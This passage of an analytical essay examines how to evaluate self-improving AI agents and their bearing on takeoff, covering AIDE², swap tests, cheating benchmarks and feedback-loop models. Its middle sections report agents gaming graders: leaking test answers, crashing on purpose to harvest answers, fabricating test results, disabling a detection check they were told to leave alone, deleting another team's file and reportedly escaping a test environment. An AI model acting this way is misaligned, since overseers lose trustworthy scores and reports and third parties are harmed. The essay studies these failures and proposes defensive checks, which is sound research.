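### Eight days of AIDE²

The agents in AIDE² do AI research, a task much closer to self-improvement than paper review is. Each agent receives a codebase and a score to raise, and edits the code until it has spent a fixed dollar budget. The starting version, AIDE₀, is a stripped-down form of an agent Weco published earlier, and always builds on its highest-scoring solution so far.

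Weco's production agent, which the company's engineers had spent two years developing, did the rewriting. It ran on Claude Opus 4.7, while the agents it rewrote ran on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. Each rewritten agent attempted three kinds of tasks: training machine-learning models, solving optimization problems like those in programming contests, and improving the harnesses of other agents. The rewritten agent could see a public score as it worked, but it was graded on private data. It replaced the current best agent only if its private grade was higher.

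In eight days the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the human-tuned agent's 0.749. Five of the seven came in the first half of the run, which doesn't look like acceleration, though seven is too few to establish a trend. In two more complete runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites. About a quarter of the graded rewrites that the system rejected had beaten the current best agent on the public score, so selecting on that score would have accepted many changes whose gains didn't carry over to private data.

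Srikanth and colleagues then tested the agents from steps 47 and 85 on four benchmarks that the run had not used. The table gives average scores with one standard error, and higher is better in every column.

| Agent | ALE-Bench (contest problems) | MLE-Bench (machine learning) | WeatherBench 2 (weather model) | FML-Bench (research code, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE₀ | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 15.0 ± 0.9 |
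| AIDE₄₇ | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 19.7 ± 1.2 |
| AIDE₈₅ | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 19.9 ± 1.1 |
| Human-tuned agent | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 0.404 ± 0.193 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |

Both evolved agents beat the starting agent on every benchmark, and that result is solid. The comparison with the human-tuned agent is more mixed. On FML-Bench the three best agents are tied, and on MLE-Bench AIDE₈₅'s lead is about the size of its standard error. The lead on ALE-Bench is large, but the human-tuned agent did no better there than the stripped-down AIDE₀, so its two years of engineering apparently did not address that kind of problem. On WeatherBench 2, a single task with three runs per agent, both evolved agents found the same family of changes in every run, while each of the other two found something comparable in at most one.

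Many of the changes in AIDE₈₅ affect how it searches for better code. It chooses among five drafting strategies, such as "conservative" and "aggressive rewrite", and favours the ones that have worked well while still trying the others. Every five steps, it tries to improve the best solution so far using a different strategy. It also replaces the full history in its prompts with a short summary, which made the typical prompt between 7 and 50 times smaller by the end of a run. Shorter prompts cost less, so a fixed budget allows more attempts. Some of the additions had no effect. One rule was meant to stop the agent from choosing a solution with a lucky score, but when the researchers replayed the test runs, they found it had never changed the choice.

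The benefit also depends on the model. On ALE-Bench, at a budget of $20 per run, Gemini 3 Flash with AIDE₈₅ scored higher than the much stronger Claude Fable 5 with AIDE₀. On MLE-Bench, however, Fable 5 did not score clearly higher with AIDE₈₅ than with AIDE₀.

The evolved agents exploited flaws in their score less often than the starting agent, AIDE₀, although nothing in the run selected for this directly. The researchers asked each agent to speed up kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors, and showed it the speed-up measured in isolation. They then put each kernel into a real training program and counted it as reward hacking if less than half of the speed-up remained or the program crashed. This happened in 55% of 38 cases with AIDE₀, 39% with AIDE₄₇ and 32% with AIDE₈₅. The rate for the human-tuned agent was 39%, three cases more than for AIDE₈₅. These figures replace those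 in Weco's July announcement, which Noqta gives as 63% for the starting agent, 34% for AIDE₈₅ and 42% for the human-tuned agent.

### The evolved agent as the improver

An agent that searches for better code more efficiently might well be better at rewriting research agents. To test this, Weco ran the whole process again for 50 steps with AIDE₄₇ as the agent to be improved, in what it calls the ignition test. AIDE₄₇ itself was the improver in three runs, and the human-tuned agent was the improver in the other three.

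The runs with AIDE₄₇ finished with an average grade of 0.780, and those with the human-tuned agent finished with 0.782. AIDE₄₇ got close to its final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-tuned agent. The result is inconclusive, as Srikanth and colleagues say. Three runs per improver could easily have missed a real difference in either direction. Some accounts, including Noqta's, instead present the result as a level of self-improvement that the system did not reach.

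A rough calculation suggests that a more conclusive comparison would require many long runs. Suppose the final grades vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.01, an invented but plausible figure. By the formula for comparing a learning agent with its baseline, detecting a true difference of 0.01 with 80% power would take 16 runs of each improver, and detecting 0.005 would take 63. Each run would last about four days at the pace of the main run. The researchers say that a definitive comparison would be too expensive, especially because the final agents would also have to be tested on outside benchmarks.

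The choice of starting agent made it harder to detect a difference between the improvers. Both sets of runs started from AIDE₄₇, which was already the product of five accepted rewrites, and ended near 0.78, about where the original run had ended. If few improvements were left to find, a good improver and an excellent one would reach the same score. Starting from AIDE₀ would have left more room for their scores to differ.

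The test used the improver that engineers had built as its baseline, because that agent had discovered AIDE₄₇. Weco reasons that returns can accelerate only if a discovered agent is better at driving the process than its discoverer. To find out whether evolution had made the research agent a better improver, an evaluator would compare AIDE₄₇ with its ancestor, AIDE₀. If AIDE₀ had finished at 0.76, for example, AIDE₄₇ would be a better improver than AIDE₀ while only equalling the human-tuned one. That comparison would probably also need fewer runs, because the gap could be larger and therefore easier to detect.

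### Freezing the improver for comparison

A less demanding test runs the same system twice, once with an improver that may change and once with a frozen one. Xu and colleagues ran this test in SelfImprove-Bench after finding that systems did not change the improver just because they were allowed to. In their main experiments, the three learning methods ended up with 915 separate changes across six games. Of these, 87.9% were to prompts and memory, 12.1% were to the harness that carries out the task, and none were to the improver or the improvement process.

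The lack of edits to the improver is unsurprising for ACE and AHE, which work on playbooks and task harnesses. HyperAgents could have edited its improver, but none of its 345 retained changes was classified as doing so. This seems to conflict with the original Hyperagents experiments, which produced new tools for the meta agent. Those experiments used different tasks and models, which may explain the difference, and the classification may matter too. GPT-5.6 Sol sorted the changes into categories, and it could have filed a note that the improver reads before its next edit under memory, even though the note helps the improver. But an editable improver can't explain a system's gains if it was never edited, so an evaluator should check the record of changes before crediting the improver.

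Xu and colleagues also applied the same mechanism to DeepSeek Harness, an existing general-purpose agent, and explicitly allowed the improver to evolve. This time, between 20.5% and 45.2% of the retained changes were to the improver, depending on the language model. They compared the DeepSeek version with one whose improver stayed fixed on new games of Combat, the card game.

| Version | Score on Combat |
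|---|---|
| DeepSeek Harness before learning | 0.751 |
| After learning, with a fixed improver | 1.207 |
| After learning, with an evolving improver | 1.326 |

The evolving improver's share of the total gain is

$$\frac{1.326 - 1.207}{1.326 - 0.751} = \frac{0.119}{0.575} \approx 21\%.$$

A fixed improver accounts for about four-fifths of the gain, and letting the improver evolve is associated with the rest. The version with the evolving improver kept fewer changes to the game-playing agent itself, about 22 compared with 27. If the difference in scores is real, the changes it kept were more useful on average.

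The remaining 21% could easily be due to chance. The results table has only one score for each version and no error bars. In the same study, changing the difficulty and order of the training games moved HyperAgents' score on the same Combat test from 1.433 to 1.332, a difference almost as large as the one credited to the evolving improver. The evolving improver also proposed more changes over the run than the fixed one, 127 compared with 85. Part of its advantage may have come from making more attempts, and a fixed improver with a larger budget could have made as many.

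Even if repeated runs confirmed the gap, this would not be a swap test, because the two versions diverged from the first edit and each improver ended up working on a different agent with different failures. The changes to the improver might have helped only with Combat, or only with that harness. The 21% figure would also probably be different after twice as many rounds.

In the same experiment, high scores were only loosely tied to changes in the improver. The version using Claude Opus 5.5 had the largest share of changes to its improver, 45.2%, but scored only 0.941. HyperAgents had the highest score, 1.433, without retaining any changes to its improver. A proper swap would freeze the final improver from the DeepSeek run and compare it with the improver from the start of that run, with each working on a fresh copy of DeepSeek Harness in a game other than Combat.

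### Improvers made of text

Such a swap is much easier when the improver is a piece of text, as in MetaSkill-Evolve, which revises a stored "meta-skill" for improving its other skills. The evaluator can save the meta-skill at the start and at the end, use each version to revise the same basic skills from the same recorded failures, and compare the revised skills on held-out tasks. Using recorded failures saves compute and removes a lot of chance variation, but the comparison then doesn't measure any skill the improver has in choosing what to practise. A third condition, with placebo text in place of the meta-skill, would show whether the meta-skill's content mattered at all.

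If the two meta-skills do equally well, the system may have had nothing to learn from. *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents* (Hu, 2026), a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, identifies three potential bottlenecks for agents that try to improve as they work. They need experience that recurs, a stored state they can use, and a reliable way to attribute failures to their causes. These bottlenecks constrain an improver more than the agent it improves. The booking assistant meets the same kind of form every week, so it has many chances to learn about forms. It has far fewer chances to learn how to write good lessons, because it can judge a lesson only when a similar request comes back.

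Failures are also hard to attribute to the right cause. Hu audited 74 reports from Toolathlon, a benchmark of tasks that require many software tools. All 74 showed problems with the benchmark itself, and only 35 also showed good evidence that the agent was at fault. In the other 39, an improver that blamed the agent for the failure would have written a lesson about an error for which there was no good evidence. Because the sample was chosen to contain a high proportion of failures, it can't be used to estimate how often Toolathlon is wrong overall.

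Faults like these can distort a swap test. If most of the failures in the test come from broken tasks, an improver that diagnoses agents well has few real agent errors to fix, so its gain will look much like the original improver's. An improver might also score higher by learning how the broken tasks are graded. The evaluator should therefore check a sample of the failures by hand before giving them to either improver.

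## Checking that the score has not been gamed

An improver that has learned to exploit a faulty grader can pass a swap test without improving the agent. Suppose a short program now grades the booking assistant in place of the office manager, and it marks a request as successful if the assistant's report contains the words "booking confirmed". A restaurant's page freezes after the assistant submits the form, but the assistant reports "booking confirmed" anyway, and the program counts a success. The improver stores a lesson: "If the page freezes after you submit, report the booking as confirmed." The score then rises, even on held-out requests, because the same program grades those too, while some of the office's guests arrive to find no table booked.

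In an ordinary test, a fluke like this raises one score once. A learning loop is more exposed because it makes many attempts and keeps whatever raises the score. If each attempt has a probability $p$ of hitting on a trick that fools the grader, the probability of finding at least one in $N$ independent attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

If each attempt independently has a $p = 1\%$ chance of finding a trick that games the score, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts finds it is 63%. Once the trick is in memory, the agent can use it on every similar task. The agent doesn't have to intend to deceive, since a rule that keeps whatever scores high will also keep the trick.

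A score can be misleading if answers leaked to the agent, the agent passed the test without doing the task, or a model scored its own work too high. Overfitting is a separate problem, in which the agent's lessons are legitimate but too narrow.

### Leaked answers

NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent solves a test task with information it wasn't meant to have. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) documented many such cases. They gave agents ten hours and one graphics processor to train a small language model for a particular benchmark. The rules forbade training on the benchmark's own questions or submitting a different model. A language model audited the runs, and any run that broke the rules received the untrained model's score.

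In an extended set of runs, the audit raised 23 contamination flags across five agents. Some agents downloaded the test questions and trained on them. Others copied questions into their "synthetic" examples, and in one case Claude Opus 4.6 added a suffix to the function names but left the logic and test cases unchanged. Some cases looked more like mistakes, though they affect the score in the same way. For example, one benchmark's public files include a section labelled "train" that contains the test questions, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max often failed to notice this.

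Opus 4.6 also studied which test questions its model had failed and wrote training data to fix those failures. A learning agent is supposed to do this with its practice tasks. It was contamination here only because the final score was based on the same questions.

Opus 4.6 had the highest average score, 23.2%, and the most flags, 12 in 84 runs, but Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 21.6% and had no flags. These results therefore don't establish a general link between capability and cheating. Rank and colleagues take the Opus 4.6 result as a sign that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat, and NIST warns that cheating could grow with capability.

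Leaked answers can account for a large part of a score. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models at cybersecurity tasks. Without any instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Many had searched the internet for published solutions or read the answer from the test's own files. Strict instructions not to cheat cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more. NIST had found cheating in only 0.3% of its logs from the same benchmark. Kouremetis considers that figure a large underestimate, but NIST reviewed older logs it had collected for other purposes, so the models and conditions differed as well as the detection method.

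A hidden test can stop leaked answers from raising the final score. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked coding agents to build other agents for tasks such as competition mathematics and software repair. The coding agents could score their work on a development set, while a sealed-off system held the answers and a separate set of test tasks. An auditing model flagged five of the 117 trials, none of which had gained anything on the hidden test.

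In one case, GPT-5.3-Codex submitted agents that crashed on purpose. Each crash produced an error message containing a question and its answer, and by repeating this the model collected all 591 development questions in science. The hidden test used different questions, so the answers were useless there. But a self-improving loop usually chooses its next version by the development score, so it could have kept the cheating agent even though the hidden test would have shown no improvement.

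Cheating was most common when honest work was nearly impossible. When Lu and colleagues withheld the key that the new agents needed to call a language model, the rules were broken in seven of eight trials. Yet the same kinds of agents almost always refused when the researchers told them outright to look for exploits, so a refusal in a safety test is weak evidence of how an agent will behave after hours of failure.

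### Passing the test without doing the task

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest case in a self-modifying agent. When the prompt got very long, the model inside the coding agent sometimes wrote a command and an invented result instead of running the command. In one example, it reported six passing tests that it had never run. The researchers had the Darwin Gödel Machine try to fix this fault by rewriting the agent's code.

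To detect invented results, the agent's code added special markers to the record of each real command. If the markers turned up in the model's own text, the model was imitating a command. The score ran from 0 to 2. One version reached 2.0 after two rewrites by removing the markers, which the researchers had told the agent not to change. The model still invented results, but the check could no longer detect them.

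The best version that did not game the score reached 1.67 in the 150-step run. Keeping only the highest scorer would have discarded this real improvement and kept the version with the sabotaged check. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of older versions, but it still favours high scorers when choosing which agent to modify next. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking functions from the agent. They report that gaming was more frequent without this precaution, but they don't give rates for either condition.

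Models differ greatly in their tendency to cheat. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published test results for 20 models. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. It counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a large file that another team was still using.

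The rates below come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Share of runs with cheating (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6 |
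| Grok 4.7 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 |

Two learning agents with the same harness and grader could therefore build up very different memories, because one model's recorded successes might include many more shortcuts than the other's. Even a low rate of cheating matters over a long run. If an agent cheated independently in 0.8% of its attempts, the chance of at least one cheated attempt in 100 would be 55%, and at 8% it would be almost certain.

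These rates won't carry over exactly to another setting, because they depend on the opportunities to cheat that the tasks offer. Gemini 3.1 Pro had no flags in PostTrainBench but one in the Meta-Agent Challenge. GPT-5.3-Codex had one substantive flag in PostTrainBench but at least three of the five in the Meta-Agent Challenge. An evaluator should measure cheating on the agent's own tasks and repeat the measurement whenever the model changes. The rate can also fall as an agent improves, as it did for AIDE²'s rewritten agents.

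### A model judging its own work

Many learning agents have no outside grader, so they decide for themselves which attempts went well. In *S³Gym*, Shi, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such self-grading can work in seven text-based games, including Minesweeper, Tetris and Snake. The agent practised on 30 rounds of an easier version of each game and predicted the reward each move would earn. The game's program calculated the true reward, but the agent did not see it. After every three practice rounds, the researchers tested the agent on three rounds of a stricter version.

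Across 116,117 moves by seven models, the accuracy of these self-judgments depended heavily on the game. In Snake, the agents were right 88% of the time about whether a move would earn a reward, partly because most moves earned nothing. In a chess variant that required exact predictions about many pieces, they were right 49.6% of the time, no better than a coin toss.

An evaluator can also work out whether the errors favour the agent. Let $s$ be the agent's own score for a move and $r$ the true reward. Then

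$$\Pr(s>0)-\Pr(r>0)=\Pr(s>0,\,r\le 0)-\Pr(s\le 0,\,r>0).$$

The left side is the amount by which the agent overstates its success rate. The right side is the share of moves it wrongly counted as successes minus the share it wrongly counted as failures. In the chess variant this is $36.5 - 13.9 = 22.6$ percentage points. In Minesweeper it is $6.2 - 11.8 = -5.6$ points, so the agents slightly understated their success rate. If the overstatement grows from round to round while the outside score stays flat, the agent is learning to grade itself more generously.

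The accuracy of the agent's self-judgments in one block of practice did not predict its gain at the next test (the correlation was −0.01). Shi and colleagues conclude that an agent also has to turn its judgments into rules it can act on. For instance, the advice "avoid walls and obstacles" didn't help GPT-4o at Snake because it left out the exact layout of the board. But each test had only three rounds, which would make the scores noisy enough to hide a moderate correlation.

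The agents sometimes improved from their own experience. They either kept the full record of past games or wrote summaries of it, and neither method was consistently better. Summaries gave more sustained improvement in 25 of the 49 combinations of model and game, and the full record in 21.

Shi and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on its own games, using its own scores to select and correct the training examples. In a game about when to trust an opponent, its score rose from 0 to an average of 8.7, with a peak of 30. In Plants-vs-Zombies, its score fell from 23 to 6 after the first update and never recovered. In three other games, it stayed at zero. An agent can therefore learn from its own judgments, but it needs an outside test to catch a collapse like the one in Plants-vs-Zombies.

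### Checks and their gaps

The most basic check is a private score on held-out tasks, which the agent never sees. It exposes most leaks and tricks that work only on the practice tasks, but it misses any flaw that the private grader shares with the practice grader, such as the search for "booking confirmed". It also can't rule out that the test questions were in the model's original training data, a risk that Lu and colleagues acknowledge for their own benchmark. Newly written tasks reduce that risk.

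The grader and the records it reads should also be kept where the agent can't change them. Zhang and colleagues hid their checking functions, but the agent's own code wrote the markers those functions relied on. For the booking assistant, the grader should look up the reservation in the restaurant's system instead of reading the assistant's report. Even a well-protected grader can leak information through its replies, as the error messages in the Meta-Agent Challenge did. Isolation also depends on the software that enforces it. InternetUA describes a July incident in which OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and data, to look for answers to a cybersecurity test.

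A second measure of the same goal can reveal a trick that the main grader rewards. Suppose the assistant's reported success rate rises from 40% to 70%, but the evaluator calls the restaurants and finds that the true rate rose from 39% to 48%. The real gain is 9 percentage points, and the other 21 points of the reported gain come from false reports. This check can't catch failures that both measures miss, such as booking the wrong kind of restaurant. The agent also shouldn't learn from the second measure, because it could then start to game that measure too.

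Reading the stored lessons takes little effort and is sometimes very effective. In PostTrainBench, one agent copied test questions from the HumanEval benchmark and labelled them with a comment that they were "exactly like HumanEval format". An evaluator should search for specific answers, names of test files, and advice about what the grader rewards. But a harmful edit can look harmless. The edit that disabled the Darwin Gödel Machine's check had the comment "Use structured format instead of text markers", which could easily pass for routine tidying. An evaluator who suspects a lesson can delete it and run both measures again. If the main score drops and the second measure doesn't, the lesson was probably a shortcut. Lessons that training has written into a model's weights can't be read or deleted this way.

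Both human and language-model reviewers can miss cheating or accuse an honest agent. In Lu and colleagues' pressure test, the auditing model agreed with a human reviewer on all eight trials, but only one of those trials was free of cheating, so the test provides little evidence about false accusations. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in command-line tasks and automatically detects when an agent takes one, so no reviewer has to judge. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Planted shortcuts give a reliable count of one kind of cheating, but an agent that ignores them may still exploit a flaw that nobody planted.

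### Work that no test can fully grade

All of these checks are harder to apply without a reliable test of good work. If the booking assistant starts planning client dinners, a program can confirm that the table exists and the price is within budget, but not that the evening suits the client. An agent that learns only from the parts of the task a program can check may neglect the rest.

*CARE*, the customer-service system, combines several partial checks because no program can certify a whole conversation as correct. One check, in simulated conversations, is whether a refund or cancellation actually went through, regardless of what the agent told the customer. Reviewers working independently inspect live conversations for failures, and a further step determines whether the model or another component was at fault. Cases used for learning never appear in the evaluation. A new version must then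 do at least as well as the old one, perform well enough in a live comparison with the existing commercial model, and get a person's approval.

CARE's results show the value of using several measures. After initial training, its model completed many more simulated cases than the untrained model but also produced more confirmed failures. Over the next five rounds, the share of conversations with a confirmed failure fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, while accuracy in simulation rose only from 93.0% to 94.1%.

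The larger improvement is on the measure that depends more on judgment. An outside language model is used both to inspect live conversations and to write the corrections CARE learns from, so CARE may partly have learned to pass that kind of inspection. This is probably not the whole explanation, because user satisfaction, as rated by customers, went from 4.6 percentage points below the commercial model's to 1.7 above it. But customers can't detect every error either, and may be happiest with a refund that the company's policy forbids.

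Zhang and colleagues suggest giving a self-improving system a part that it can't modify, which can evaluate and halt the rest. This would prevent the system from tampering with the standard used to evaluate it, but the standard itself could still be poor.

For tasks like planning the client dinners, an evaluator can also ask people to compare plans from the old and new versions without telling them which is which. If 100 independent comparisons favour the new version 60 times, the standard error is about five comparisons, so the preference is probably real. Some reviewers should be specialists with time to check the facts, because an agent can learn to write more convincing plans without planning better dinners.

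## Judging what the result means for takeoff

An agent's gains affect takeoff only if they speed up AI development. The booking assistant could pass every test described so far, including a swap test of the way it writes lessons, without affecting takeoff, because better restaurant bookings don't help anyone build better AI. To judge an agent's effect on takeoff, an evaluator needs to know the strength of the wider loop in which AI systems help build their successors, and how much the agent's learning adds to it.

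### When feedback keeps growing

Suppose a laboratory's AI becomes one unit better at AI research. During the next development cycle, this lets the laboratory make $g$ further units of improvement that it would not otherwise have made. In the cycle after that, those $g$ units bring $g \times g$ more, and so on. The total is

$$S = 1 + g + g^2 + g^3 + \dots$$

Everything after the first term equals $g$ times the whole series, so the sum $S$ satisfies $S = 1 + gS$. If $g$ is below 1, this gives $S = 1/(1-g)$. If $g$ is 1 or more, the terms never shrink and the sum grows without limit.

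| | After 2 cycles | After 5 | After 10 | After 20 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $g = 0.3$ | 1.39 | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| $g = 0.8$ | 2.44 | 3.69 | 4.57 | 4.95 | 5 |
| $g = 1.1$ | 3.31 | 7.72 | 18.5 | 64.0 | None |

With $g = 0.3$, feedback adds less than half of the original improvement. With $g = 0.8$, it multiplies the improvement by five, which would be very valuable to a laboratory, but each gain is still smaller than the last. The same is true of the earlier example, in which each gain was 0.88 times the previous one and the total approached $10/(1-0.88)$, or about 83. Only the last row of the table describes a runaway process, and after two cycles it is not far ahead of the row above it. A researcher could easily fail to tell the two apart using measurements as noisy as most benchmark scores.

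### Diminishing returns, delay and compute

In practice $g$ will change as research proceeds. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, divides it into parts that someone could in principle measure separately:

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}.$$

Here $a$ is how much a small gain in AI capability would raise research productivity if the laboratory could use it fully, $\chi$ is the share of that benefit that survives testing, training and deployment and reaches the next system, and $\sigma$ is how quickly further progress gets harder. As with $g$, small improvements grow from cycle to cycle when $\mathcal{R}$ is above 1 and fade when it is below 1.

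For example, suppose a small gain in capability would raise research productivity by 12%, but the laboratory loses half of that increase because results pile up waiting for review. The same gain in capability also makes the next one 8% harder to achieve. Then $\mathcal{R} = 0.5 \times 12/8 = 0.75$. If faster reviews let the laboratory keep three-quarters of the productivity gain, $\mathcal{R}$ rises to 1.125, and the loop crosses the threshold even though the AI is no more capable than before. Burtsev therefore treats the threshold as a property of the whole research process that need not coincide with any particular level of intelligence.

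The loop can also fall back below the threshold. In Burtsev's model, $\sigma$ rises steeply as a research approach nears its limit, so a period of self-amplifying progress ends by itself unless a new architecture or training method raises that limit.

How fast research gets harder is therefore one of the main points of disagreement about takeoff. In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought considered this question for software alone. They defined $r$ as the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research effort put into it doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, and software that is twice as efficient lets twice as many AI researchers run on the same chips. If the extra researchers don't get in each other's way, each doubling of efficiency takes $2^{1/r - 1}$ times as long as the one before. With $r = 1.2$, each doubling takes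 about 11% less time than the last. With $r = 0.8$, each takes about 19% more, so progress slows down. Eth and Davidson judged that $r$ is probably around or above 1, with a lot of uncertainty. If $r$ stayed at 1.2 forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into about nine times the length of the first. That is impossible, so $r$ would have to fall at some point, and the disagreement is about how much software would improve before then.

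An improvement has no effect on later research until it is part of a system that researchers use. This delay limits the speed of a runaway process but doesn't prevent it. Burtsev shows that even with unlimited research effort, a small lead can grow no faster than $\ln \mathcal{R}/\tau$ per year, where $\tau$ is the delay in years. With $\mathcal{R} = 1.5$ and a delay of six months, the lead doubles about every ten months at best. Cutting the delay to three months would halve that time.

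Burtsev also ran the whole model with a fixed half-year delay and different values of $a$. In the table, AGI means broad competence across a chosen set of tasks, and ASI means much higher performance on those tasks.

| Feedback strength $a$ | Years to AGI | Years to ASI | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
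| 6 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 |

The dates themselves mean little, because Burtsev set the 24 years to match expert surveys with median dates around 2050, and no data yet constrain $a$ or the rate at which progress gets harder. Comparing the rows is more useful. In the row for 0.5, feedback brings ASI forward by 22 years even though $\mathcal{R}$ stays below 1 throughout, so feedback too weak to cause runaway progress can still matter a great deal. Stronger feedback also shortens the gap between AGI and ASI much more than the wait for AGI. Two forecasters who nearly agree about when AGI will arrive may therefore disagree widely about how long people will have to react before ASI.

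In these models, a laboratory also needs enough compute to run a more capable system at all. Burtsev assumes, for illustration, that ASI needs 100 times as much compute as AGI. If the laboratory has eight times the compute needed to run AGI when its software reaches that level, hardware never slows it down. If it has twice as much as AGI needs, it runs short between AGI and ASI. If it has only three-quarters as much, both AGI and ASI are delayed.

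Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and this matters more for a takeoff driven by software. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that better algorithms come from investment in compute. In its model, a slowdown in compute also slows the growth in the length of task that AI can complete, and software alone can't produce runaway progress. The model assumes that last point, so it isn't evidence against Forethought's view. The underlying disagreement is about how far better thinking can replace experiments.

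### How an agent's lessons could enter the loop

Every copy of an agent can use what one copy learns. Suppose a pitfall turns up in one restaurant request out of 100,000. An assistant that handles 50 requests a month would take 2,000 months on average to meet it once. Ten thousand assistants would together meet it about five times a month, and a shared memory could then give all of them the lesson. This works only if the lessons hold for other users, customers allow the sharing, and something filters out bad lessons, because a shortcut like the haversine trick would also spread to every copy. Sharing mostly makes learning faster. It strengthens the feedback only if some shared lessons make the copies better at learning.

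Burtsev's model includes a related effect in which laboratories whose own loops are too weak to sustain themselves become self-amplifying together. If two laboratories each have an internal $\mathcal{R}$ of 0.7, and improvements at each add 0.4 to the other, the combined value is 1.1. The same arithmetic would apply to groups of agents that pass on research methods, though nobody has measured the values for them.

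A laboratory can also train its next model on agents' experience, which puts the lessons into the model's weights. ACE-RL and the two cycles of MASS did this on a small scale. The laboratory would need the right to use the records and reliable grades for them, because training on failures graded as successes would teach the model those errors. It would also have to wait for the next training run. And the experience has to contain something useful for AI research. Training on a million restaurant bookings, for example, might make a model excellent at using web forms without making it better at designing its successor.

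Agents that learn to do AI research would contribute most directly to takeoff. Their lessons would have to carry over to new research problems, and laboratories would have to use the results in real models. AIDE² is the best published example of the first part, but Weco's swap test did not settle whether its evolved agent was a better improver.

A December benchmark shows that current agents are much better at some areas of AI research than others. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes 45 tasks in ten areas of AI development, which about 60 researchers contributed for Scale Labs. Each task gives the agent a working solution to improve, and a hidden test measures how much of the gap between that solution and a perfect result the agent closes. GPT-6.2 Astra closed 29.7% of the gap on average and Claude Fable 5.2 closed 27.4%, but no model averaged more than 6.2% on pre-training,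 the first and largest stage of training a model.

Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement "isn't here yet", but their scores don't quite establish that. A perfect result, such as zero error, may be impossible for anyone to reach, and the feedback condition depends on how one improvement affects the next, not on a minimum test score. The weak results on pre-training are stronger evidence, because an agent that can't improve pre-training leaves a large part of the loop to people.

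### How much learning on the job would add

Some people think that learning from experience is the main thing today's AI lacks. In a 2025 essay, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that language models are less useful than their test scores suggest because they don't improve at a job over months as a person does. He compared relying on written notes to teaching the saxophone by having each student play once, make a mistake and leave, then expecting the next student to play well after reading notes about the mistake. The notes would help a little, but nobody would learn the instrument. Patel expected a very large effect if AI could learn on the job, because copies doing every kind of work could pool what they learned. Such a system might become superhuman even without further progress in algorithms.

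"Welcome to the Era of Experience", a 2025 essay by the reinforcement-learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton, reaches a similar conclusion by considering the supply of data. It argues that learning from human text is running into limits, and that future agents will learn mainly from long streams of their own actions and the results. Unlike a collection of human text, this experience gets better as the agent does. That creates a feedback loop, but the same loop made game-playing programs very strong without making them any better at designing game-playing programs.

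*The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer on AI capability trends, mentions continual learning as a possible breakthrough that could speed up progress, as reasoning models did.

The opposing view is that improvements to a harness are temporary, because the next model absorbs them or makes them unnecessary. It draws on Sutton's own earlier essay, "The Bitter Lesson" (2019), which observed that general methods using more computation kept overtaking systems that relied on hand-built knowledge. Several results fit this view. GPT-5-mini with no memory scored slightly higher on WebArena than Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored with ReasoningBank, and AIDE²'s evolved harness gave the strong model Fable 5 no clear advantage on machine-learning tasks.

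Even a more capable model can't know that a particular restaurant rejects parties larger than four. Hippo's carefully managed lessons raised the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, a strong recent model, by almost nine points. So the lessons that stay useful are mainly local knowledge, while general working habits are easier for the next model to absorb. This weakens the case that memory will drive takeoff, because local facts about restaurants or legal clauses do little for AI research, while a general habit such as testing one change at a time helps a lot.

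A harness gain can still matter after a new model absorbs it. If a better memory speeds up a laboratory's research by 10% for six months, the laboratory can put more progress into its next model, even if that model no longer needs the memory. When the next model improves because it trained on the agent's experience, absorption is how the gain enters the self-improvement loop. An evaluator should therefore count a gain if it either outlasted the old model or helped to build the new one.

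### Measuring acceleration inside a laboratory

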